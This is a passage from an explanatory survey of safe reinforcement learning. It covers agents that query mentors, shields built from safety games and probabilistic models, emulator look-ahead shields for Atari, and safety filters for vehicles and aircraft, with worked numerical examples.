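In a second test, the learner had to land a simulated spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground. One intervention confined it to a narrow funnel above the pad, and the other to a wide one. Turchetta and colleagues trained ten learners under each arrangement and then tested them without a teacher.

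| Training arrangement | Average failures in training | Failures after training | Successful landings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 90.1% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 30.0% | 72.4% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 17.6% | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% | 88.4% |

The teacher prevented almost every failure in training, but its best learners still failed about one landing in ten afterwards, slightly more often than learners that had no teacher. The same sequence also worked for learners with noisy sensors or a smaller neural network. The resets moved the spacecraft to a safe position and set its speed to zero, which would be hard to do outside a simulator.

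### How rarely an agent can ask

An agent that asks at every step is as safe as its teacher but never becomes independent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analysed how far the questions can be reduced. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x and either chooses an action itself or queries a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Let μ(x, y) be the chance of surviving a round with input x and action y. The chance of surviving all the rounds is the product

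μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

On the delivery robot's wet ledge μ is 0.7. The agent never observes μ. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor also approaches zero. A low average risk per round would not be enough, because small risks add up over many rounds.

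The agent also has to be able to apply an answer to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action for x, then for any two inputs

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

In other words, using the mentor's advice for a similar input costs little, and the cost shrinks with the distance.

Even so, Plaut and colleagues proved that querying the mentor only rarely does not work in general. For any algorithm whose share of queries approaches zero, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1, which means that the agent almost certainly does not survive where the mentor certainly would.

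The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and an answer in one section gives no information about any other. The wrong action is slightly dangerous, and the danger is greatest in the middle of the section.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 queries, with L = 1. At least 90% of the sections never receive a query, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. That makes about 450,000 mistakes, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per mistake. The agent's chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

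The proof requires more sections than the agent can query once each, but fewer sections than rounds, because with as many sections as rounds each mistake does so little damage that the agent has a fair chance of surviving. Such a number of sections exists whenever the number of queries grows more slowly than T.

### When the mentor's rule is learnable

The negative result depends on allowing the mentor's policy to be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues obtained a positive result by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies containing the mentor's, and that this class is simple in one of two senses.

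One sense is a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an ideal learner might have to make if an opponent chose every input and revealed the right answer after each guess. The other is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of two actions. The VC condition also requires smooth inputs, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. (This σ has nothing to do with the noise in PI-SRL.)

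Suppose the delivery robot knows that its mentor takes the long route whenever the water is deeper than some fixed limit, but doesn't know the limit. Such rules have a VC dimension of 1 and an infinite Littlestone dimension. The robot can therefore rely on the theorem if the water depths vary smoothly.

To limit the number of mistakes, the algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. In each round it picks a policy at random according to the weights. It then looks for the nearest earlier query on which the mentor chose the action this policy proposes. If that query is too far away, the agent asks the mentor, which limits how bad each mistake can be. It also asks at random now and then to keep the weights accurate.

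For two actions and inputs described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues proved that

expected regret = O( (dL/σ) T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T )
expected queries = O( T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ( (d/σ) log T + Dⁿ ) )

where d is the dimension of the policy class and D is the greatest distance between any two inputs the agent sees. The σ drops out in the Littlestone case. If D stays bounded, regret approaches zero and queries take up a shrinking share of the rounds.

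### Mistakes that lead to worse states

In the 2024 model, regret compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs the agent encounters, so if an early mistake leaves the agent in a hopeless state, the mentor is evaluated in that state too. The model also accounts only for survival.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) removed both limits in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent acts in an MDP with no resets, possibly infinitely many states, and actions it cannot undo. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the agent falls into a trap at the first step and the mentor avoids it, the agent's regret therefore keeps growing.

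They proved that an algorithm for avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If its total survival loss, summed over rounds, is at most R under every suitable choice of μ, its reward regret is at most (T + 1)R. Roughly speaking, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ending up on a worse path costs at most T. Because R approaches zero as T grows, the regret grows more slowly than T:

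expected regret = O( L T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ) )
expected queries = O( T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]) )

As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states and irreversible actions. It is a long way from practical use. Ignoring constants and the other factors, the share of steps with a query shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of state variables. After a million steps, that share is about 3% with one state variable and 59% with the helicopter's 12. Reducing the helicopter's share to 10% would take 10²⁶ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recordings could considerably reduce the number of queries.

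They also describe their agent as having no prior knowledge of the environment. It has no prior knowledge of the transitions and rewards, but it knows the mentor's policy class and can measure perfectly how similar two states are. They acknowledge that recognising unfamiliar inputs reliably is itself a major unsolved problem.

### Late, mistaken and differently informed teachers

Both theorems assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A person might manage this for a parked delivery robot, but could hardly do so for a helicopter that needs a correction within a tenth of a second. The agent would have to ask early enough to wait for the answer, and the theorems don't account for this delay.

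The teacher's policy must also depend only on the state that the agent observes. Suppose the teacher can see rain that the robot's camera misses, and answers "ledge" on the 90% of trips that are dry and "long route" on the 10% that are rainy. The camera's images look identical in both cases, so no policy based on them can match both answers. The robot may well settle on the ledge and fall when it rains, even though the teacher's answers were all correct.

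An agent can do as well as a teacher who is sometimes wrong and still have accidents. Suppose the delivery robot's teacher overlooks the water on one wet trip in 20 and sends the robot along the ledge. That causes 1.5 falls per 1,000 trips, and a robot that falls just as often has zero regret relative to the teacher. Plaut and colleagues allow such a mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. They suggest avoiding high-stakes applications that lack an almost perfectly safe mentor.

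A learner can do better than a mentor who is safe but inefficient. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Kosoy that an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The proof covers only finitely many states and possible environments.

PI-SRL still learned to hover a helicopter almost optimally when its starting policy crashed occasionally, though with more crashes during learning. When the starting policy crashed in nearly every episode, PI-SRL improved but stopped improving well short of that level.

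Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, designed an algorithm for teachers who may break the safety constraint. Each update has three steps:

1. Change the policy to increase the expected reward.
2. Move it back to within a set distance of the teacher's policy.
3. Move it to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within budget.

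The learner's permitted distance from the teacher starts small and grows whenever the cost rises or the reward drops. The learner therefore follows the teacher closely at first and gains more freedom if the teacher's example proves dangerous or unhelpful.

Yang and colleagues report ten times fewer constraint violations and 40% more reward on average than competing methods on five control tasks, including one with demonstrations from a human driver. The algorithm limits expected cost, and its implementation uses approximations, so individual runs can still exceed the limit. It can correct an unsafe teacher because it receives a cost signal that does not come from the teacher. Plaut and colleagues' agent has no such signal, so it cannot tell the mentor's mistakes from good advice.

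## Shields: blocking unsafe actions with a model or an emulator

Unlike a human teacher, a shield is a program, and engineers can prove its corrections are right as long as the safety rule and the environment model behind it are right.

### Turning a safety rule into a game

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank to explain the construction. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and must learn to keep energy use low. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

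They write these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so half of the valve rule reads

G( (open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed) )

Whenever the valve closes, it must stay closed for two more seconds. A computer translates the rules into a safety automaton, which is a finite set of states with a transition for each possible event. The automaton's state records the valve's position and how recently it changed. Any forbidden event leads to an error state.

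The second input is an abstraction, a finite model that must cover everything the real environment might do but can leave out detail. In the tank's abstraction, the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1. The level can therefore rise by up to 2 litres in a second with the valve open, or drop by up to 1 with it closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities. It also omits energy, so the agent still has to learn that part of the task.

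Pairing the states of the automaton with those of the abstraction produces a game, which has 602 states for the tank. One player picks the agent's actions. The other picks the environment's responses and may choose the worst that the abstraction allows. The first player wins if the game never reaches an error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the first player can win whatever responses the other picks. It is the finite counterpart of the safe set in control theory.

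The shield permits only actions that keep the game in the winning region. For the tank, it does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 99. When the level is too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, enough for three seconds of outflow with the valve closed.

### Computing the winning region

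The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual algorithm, which works backwards from failure:

1. Delete all the failure states.
2. Delete every remaining state in which each available action has at least one response that leads to a deleted state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

The states that remain form the winning region. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game, but the game can be very large.

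Suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards a drop that is 1 to 8 m away, at a speed of 0 to 3 m/s. This gives 32 states. Each second, the robot can brake, keep its speed or accelerate, which changes its speed by at most 1 m/s. It then travels for one second at the new speed. If it is moving, it may slide one extra metre. It falls when the distance reaches zero.

| Speed | Deleted in round 1 | Deleted in round 2 | Winning region |
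|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | none | none | 1–8 m |
| 1 m/s | none | none | 1–8 m |
| 2 m/s | 1–2 m | none | 3–8 m |
| 3 m/s | 1–3 m | 4–5 m | 6–8 m |

At 2 m/s and 2 m from the edge, braking slows the robot only to 1 m/s. If it slides, it covers 2 m and falls, so the first round deletes this state. At 3 m/s and 5 m from the edge, the robot cannot fall in the next second if it brakes. But it would travel 2 m and might slide 1 m more, which would leave it 2 m from the edge at 2 m/s. The first round deleted that state, so the second round deletes this one. A third round deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops with 25 states left.

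The shield can now check any proposed action against the table. If the robot is 5 m from the edge, moving at 1 m/s, and proposes to accelerate, it may end up 2 m away at 2 m/s, so the shield blocks the action. From 6 m away, the same action leaves the robot at least 3 m from the edge, so the shield allows it.

### When the abstraction is wrong

The robot's shield depends on the assumption that a slide adds at most 1 m. Suppose a slide can really add 2 m. The shield lets the robot travel at 2 m/s when it is 3 m from the edge, because braking should take no more than 2 m. With the longer slide, braking takes 3 m and the robot falls.

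In the game, any event that the abstraction rules out leads to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, which counts as a permanent win for the agent's side. As a result, the shield does not guard against these events. If one does happen, the guarantee no longer applies.

The designer could allow for a 2 m slide from the start, but this more cautious abstraction would make the shield more restrictive, increasing the minimum distance at 3 m/s from 6 m to 8 m. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a rule violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. The shield may therefore block actions that would be safe in the real environment.

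The basic construction also assumes that the shield has access to the current state. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extended shields to handle delayed observations and tested them in simulated cars.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

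The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield can affect how well the agent does its task. In the earlier example of an agent at position 0 that may not move to −1, a post-shield that substitutes the nearest permitted move leaves the agent where it is, so it earns nothing. A pre-shield removes the move to −1 from the agent's options, so the agent takes the best remaining move and earns the reward at position 1. Alshiekh and colleagues get the same result from a post-shield by having the agent submit a ranked list of actions, of which the shield carries out the first safe one.

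A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that several common algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-learning, have such versions. A post-shield works with any algorithm and with an already trained policy, so it is the natural choice for repairing an existing agent. The designer has to decide which action the post-shield substitutes for an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest.

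Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four simulated tasks:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls or a moving opponent. In one of the two worlds, it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row.
- **Driving.** A car had to circle a block without hitting the walls. The shield received only the information that a given side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.
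- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. It was also not allowed to surface with enough oxygen and no rescued divers on board.
- **The water tank.** The agent controlled the valve described above.

The grid-world, driving and tank shields each took two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when training ended. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged. Across the four tasks, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

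These models were unlikely to be wrong. The grid-world shields used precise models, the Seaquest shield read its inputs from the simulator's internal state, and Alshiekh and colleagues built the tank simulation themselves. They say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this need is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state.

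### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield can block the wet ledge using a model that includes the possibility of a fall but not its 30% probability. This makes the model easier to write, but the shield cannot distinguish likely falls from very unlikely ones. Like Heger's worst-case learner, it would keep the delivery robot off the dry ledge because of a one-in-a-million gust. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and no classical shield exists.

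Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore gave each action a risk, defined as the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and then makes the safest possible choices. Their shield allows an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in that state

where the designer sets δ between 0 and 1. Dividing by δ shows that the highest allowed risk is the lowest available risk divided by δ. For three actions with risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, the rule gives these results:

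| δ | Highest allowed risk | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | all three |

The paper's introduction describes δ as the amount by which an action may increase the risk, but in the formal definition δ limits a ratio, so a larger δ makes the shield stricter.

The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one allowed action. The amount of risk the shield allows depends on how risky the safest action is. If the safest action has a 40% risk and δ is 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 80%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, for any δ above zero. The delivery robot always has the risk-free long route, so this shield would still keep it off the dry ledge because of the gust.

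### Pac-Man behind a shield

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, who has to collect all the dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first watched ghosts in small mazes and counted how often each one moved in each direction, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. From these counts they built an MDP for the larger mazes that contained only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it was. Leaving out the dots reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².

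Even that is too many to analyse at once, so they computed the risk separately for each situation and ghost, and looked only ten steps ahead. They also limited the horizon because the chance of eventually being caught in an unlimited run is often 100% whatever Pac-Man does, and because errors in the learned ghost model accumulate with every step. The shield for the largest maze still took about six hours to compute on one processor core.

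The table shows averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but the shielded agent rarely won against three ghosts and never won against four. Jansen and colleagues explain that several ghosts can encircle Pac-Man, and that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid this for a whole game.

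In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other vehicles. It completed 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% when a shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. Shielding more crossings made little difference, so a designer who knows which crossings are dangerous can save much of the computation by shielding only those.

The Pac-Man shield's model came from data instead of an engineer's description, but the data came from watching ghosts before the shielded agent began to learn. The computed risks are reliable only if the ghosts in the larger mazes behave the same way.

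### Small risks that add up

A shield that checks each action separately does not limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows this with an agent that passes through three stages. In each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of immediate failure. The third stage has an unavoidable 10% chance of failure.

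Suppose the designer wants a total risk of at most 20%. If the agent takes the first gamble and then plays safe, its risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The rule used by Jansen and colleagues allows the gamble with δ = 0.5, because half of 19% is less than the lowest available risk of 10%. If the agent survives, it faces the same risks at the second stage, so the shield allows the second gamble too. An agent that takes both gambles fails 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time. A fixed limit of 20% on the risk of each action would also allow both gambles.

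*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar case and accepts this result. A rule that accounted for earlier risks would forbid actions because of dangers the agent has already survived, and would be conservative and hard to compute. Accepting the result is reasonable if only future risk matters, but a manufacturer that has promised a failure rate of at most 20% needs a limit on the risk over the whole run.

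Heck and colleagues also proved that no shield can guarantee such a limit without sometimes interfering with a policy that respects it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each offering a safe action and a fatal action that always causes failure, and the failure rate must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, whichever room it is, fails half the time and so respects the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails.

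When the agent proposes the fatal action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If the shield allows the action in both rooms, it lets through a policy that always fails. The proof covers every limit strictly between 0 and 1. When the limit is 0, a classical shield guarantees safety and never blocks a safe policy.

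Their alternative starts with a classical shield and adds permissions one at a time, each for a particular history of events. Before adding one, the algorithm checks that even the riskiest policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the example, it can permit the fatal action in whichever room comes up first, but not in the other.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a simulated drone delivery task with a 20% limit on the chance of failure. A policy trained only for reward failed 24% of the time. The classical shield prevented every failure but allowed only 21% of the policy's choices. A version of the δ rule that limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio allowed every choice, so it did not reduce the failure rate. The shield that added permissions during operation allowed 54% of choices and kept failures to 16%. On a larger drone task, however, the difference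 rule allowed 92% of choices with 14% failures, while the shield that added permissions allowed 73% with 20% failures. The difference rule can work better in practice, but it cannot be relied on to keep failures within the limit.

All of these shields require a known model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, 2025) also gives a strict probabilistic guarantee during both training and deployment by adding information to the agent's state, but only where the safety-relevant transition probabilities are known.

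### Shielding tools in 2026

Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, a software library that adds probabilistic shields to standard reinforcement learning code. These shields block actions whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the least risky ones. With a limit of 0.1%, such a shield would let the delivery robot take the dry ledge despite the rare gust but would block the wet ledge.

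In one test, an agent had to cross ground beside lava with a 10% chance of slipping. Shields with limits of 1% and 0.1% kept violations low throughout training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but continued to fall into the lava.

Pranger and Könighofer describe the model as the main remaining obstacle. TempestPy can generate one automatically for their own collection of grid worlds, but for other tasks the user has to write it in a specialised modelling language. The software also represents every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the most advanced methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

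### Looking ahead in an emulator

Atari games are beyond the reach of such tools. An emulator reproduces the original console in software, but the rules of each game are hidden in machine code. The console's 128 bytes of memory alone can hold about 10³⁰⁸ different combinations of values, so no computer could check them all. The bounded-prescience shield of Giacobbe and Kroening uses the emulator to check only what could happen within the next H steps:

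1. Starting from the agent's favourite action, follow the agent's own policy in the emulator for H steps, or until the game ends.
2. If this path breaks the safety property, rewind the emulator and try other continuations, then other first actions in the agent's order of preference.
3. Carry out the most preferred action that begins a safe path.
4. If no action begins a safe path, carry out the agent's original choice.

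With n actions available at each step, the shield may have to try up to n^H paths. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so the worst case is about 1.9 million paths for H = 5 and 3.6 trillion for H = 10. The shield usually needs far fewer, because the agent's own path is safe from most states and the shield stores unsafe paths from one step to the next.

One safe path is enough because the emulator always responds to the same actions in the same way, so the shield can follow that path exactly. The safety game, in contrast, has to cover every possible response. But a path that is safe for H steps may still end in a state where failure is unavoidable.

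The robot rolling towards the drop shows how this can happen. Suppose it is 8 m from the edge, moving at 2 m/s, and always slides the extra metre. If it accelerates, it travels 4 m and is then 4 m from the edge at 3 m/s. If it then brakes, it ends up 1 m from the edge at 2 m/s, and braking again sends it over. With H = 2, the shield allows the acceleration because no fall occurs within two steps. With H = 3, it blocks the acceleration. A shield that uses the winning region avoids this error because the region accounts for all future steps.

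### Forty-three rules for Atari agents

Giacobbe and Kroening first measured how safe existing agents were without a shield. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games and classed some of them as shallow or minimal. With a shallow property, such as not firing so often that the gun overheats in *Assault*, an agent could have avoided any violation by acting differently within the previous ten frames. An agent must satisfy a minimal property, such as hitting at least one pin in *Bowling*, to reach even 10% of a human player's score.

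The researchers acknowledge that they chose the properties subjectively. One property requires a strike with every ball in *Bowling*, which demands near-perfect play more than safety. The number of violations therefore depends partly on how strict the chosen properties are.

Seven agents, trained with five well-known learning algorithms, were tested on each of 43 properties, for a total of 301 analyses. Each analysis consisted of 30 runs that began after different numbers of idle steps, and an agent passed only if all 30 runs were safe. The agents passed 72 analyses, or 24%. Twenty-four properties were violated by all seven agents, and only four were satisfied by all seven. In most analyses, either all 30 runs were safe or none were, so the violations were usually consistent rather than occasional.

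Agents that earned more reward also tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69 between reward and the share of safe runs. Three of the four properties that every agent satisfied were minimal ones, which an agent has to learn in order to score at all. Some agents managed the much harder task of never losing a life in certain games, but all seven let the gun overheat in *Assault*. Training for reward taught the agents to be safe mainly where a good score required it.

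Giacobbe and Kroening then added a shield with H = 5 to two of the agents, DQN and IQN. Without further training, both satisfied all the shallow properties in all 30 runs. The shield also corrected violations of some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs.

For many other properties, the shield made no difference. DQN had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield, and IQN had none on 21. In *Bowling*, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses every pin, so the shield would need to look that far ahead to prevent the miss. A faster computer would hardly help, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with H.

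The shielded agents scored only slightly higher on average than the unshielded ones. Giacobbe and Kroening suggest this may be why ordinary training had not removed the violations, because the agents had little to gain from avoiding them.

### What the emulator provides

The shield's predictions were exact because it searched the same emulator the agent acted in. The only randomness in these tests was the number of idle steps at the start of each run, and those steps ended before the shield looked ahead.

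Researchers often make Atari games less predictable. One common method, sticky actions, repeats the previous action with a probability of about 25% instead of carrying out the new one. If each of five planned actions differs from the one before it, the agent carries out the whole plan correctly only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of the time. The agent would then usually not follow the path that the shield had checked.

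Another method repeats each action a random number of times (three, four or five). The shield would then have to check three outcomes for each action, which raises the worst case for H = 5 from 1.9 million paths to about 459 million. It would also have to find a safe response to every outcome instead of a single safe path. The safety game solves this problem.

A robot in the street cannot return to an earlier moment after a bad outcome, so it would have to look ahead in a simulator that may be inaccurate. The Atari study therefore shows what a shield can achieve when it can predict the next few steps perfectly. Because the emulator contained a complete model of each game, the study does not show that a shield needs less knowledge than a learner.

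The emulator also could not determine which outcomes were unsafe. For some properties, Giacobbe and Kroening could use the game's score or remaining lives. For others, they had to write programs that tracked objects or checked the colours of particular pixels. They report that writing these programs was by far the most laborious way to define a property, and the most error-prone.

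## Safety filters for robots and vehicles

A designer can list all 32 states of a simple robot rolling towards a drop, but a real car's position and speed can take infinitely many values. Engineers call an action corrector for such a continuous system a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that shields work on a finite abstraction, while filters work directly on the continuous states. Both aim to block any action that would lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

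### Why a filter has to act early

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / (2 × 5) = 100 / 10 = 10 m

so a filter must start braking when the car is 10 m from the wall. A filter that looked only for a collision in the next state would act much too late. If it checked ten times per second, the car would travel 1 m between checks, so the filter would predict no collision until the car was 1 m away. Braking over that last metre would only slow the car to about 9.5 m/s before it hit the wall.

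Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish between a constraint set and a safe set. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at present, which here means every state in which the car has not hit the wall. The safe set contains only the states from which the car can still stop. If d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed towards it, the car is in the safe set when

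h = d − v²/10 ≥ 0

According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can violate no constraint now and still make a later disaster inevitable. For example, a car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it isn't in the safe set because it can no longer avoid hitting it.

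The boundary of the safe set depends on how hard the car can brake. If a wet road halves the maximum deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 20 m to stop. A filter still set for 5 m/s² would start braking 10 m from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 7 m/s.

Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that uses the largest possible safe set. It leaves an action unchanged if the action keeps the system in that set, and otherwise substitutes one that does. This set is usually hard to find, and the four main filter designs deal with that in different ways.

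### Switching to a backup policy

The simplex design switches between the agent's policy and a backup policy, such as braking as hard as possible. The filter receives the current state and the proposed action, and uses a model of the dynamics to run these steps:

1. Predict the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. Check whether that state is in the safe set.
3. If it is, carry out the proposed action. If not, carry out the backup policy's action.

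Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the filter runs every 0.1 seconds. If the policy proposes a constant speed, the car will be 11 m away at the next check and will need 10 m to stop, so the filter allows the action. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 5 m/s², the car will be 10.975 m away at 10.5 m/s and will need 11.025 m to stop, so the filter brakes instead.

This check uses an explicit safe set, defined by the formula for h. Engineers may not have such a formula for a complicated vehicle, so the filter can instead simulate the backup policy from the predicted state. It allows the proposed action if the simulated path stays within all limits and ends in a backup set, a small region where the backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. The car's backup set contains the states where it is stopped in front of the wall. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so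 its backup set might be a circle that it can safely keep flying.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) note that an explicit set is usually faster to check, but that a precise one is difficult to define without being too cautious. Simulation avoids this difficulty but requires more computing during operation, and longer simulations are more sensitive to errors in the model. Designers can shorten the simulations by finding a larger backup set in advance.

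The backup policy does not have to find a safe path every time, because when it fails, the filter can follow the last path it verified until the system reaches the backup set. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an unverified program, such as a neural network, can therefore propose backup paths, as long as the filter checks each one before relying on it.

The main weakness of the simplex design is its abruptness. Suppose the car's policy always proposes full acceleration. From 12 m, one step of full braking leaves just enough room for one step of full acceleration, and then the filter has to brake again. This jerking, known as chatter, can wear out equipment and alarm passengers. A latched filter reduces chatter by keeping the backup policy in control until the system meets a separate release condition.

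A simplex filter can also stop the car unnecessarily, for example when the car could steer around the wall but its backup policy can only brake.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the correction more gradual. The designer supplies a function h that is at least zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then limits how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −κh

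where κ is a positive constant. (More general versions replace κh with another increasing function of h.) The car may approach the wall quickly while h is large, but once h reaches zero it may not fall any further.

If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/5, and the condition becomes

u ≤ 5(κh/v − 1)

With κ = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter gives these limits:

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
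|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter begins to restrict the car earlier than a simplex filter would, but it avoids a sudden switch to full braking.

When an action has several parts, such as steering and braking, the filter finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one by solving a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation:

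minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖²
subject to a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0 for each safety rule, with u within the system's physical limits

Here x is the state, and a(x) and b(x) come from the barrier condition. For the car, a(x) = −v/5 and b(x) = κh − v. This form requires the action to enter the dynamics linearly.

The filter fails if no available action satisfies the constraints. Suppose the designer wrongly assumes that the car can brake at 10 m/s², and so uses h = d − v²/20. At 5 m from the wall and 10 m/s, h is zero and the condition requires braking at 10 m/s². The car can brake at only 5 m/s², so the quadratic programme has no solution and the car crashes.

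Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain that systematic ways to construct safe sets exist when control inputs are unlimited, but that realistic limits make the problem much harder. Their own filter, Guardrails, gets its barrier function by simulating a backup manoeuvre and taking the smallest safety margin along the way. Instead of solving a quadratic programme, it blends two commands:

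u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a positive constant that sets how sharply control passes to the backup. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. At the limit, λ is one and the backup manoeuvre takes over.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet with a human pilot on board. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot deliberately flew towards limits on altitude, acceleration and airspace. In the altitude test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It also kept the aircraft out of the restricted airspace.

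Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but the force on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. They had modelled the aircraft as a single point with a simple delay in its controls, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way. The aircraft also bounced up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits. A stronger blend would reduce the bouncing but give the pilot less control.

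### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe path instead of simulating one fixed manoeuvre. The designer supplies an approximate model f of the dynamics, a set W of possible errors in that model, and a terminal set with a controller that can keep the system inside it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, give a general formulation. In a simpler version, the filter plans H actions, u₀ to u_{H−1}, to

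minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖²

subject to these conditions:

- X₀ contains the current state.
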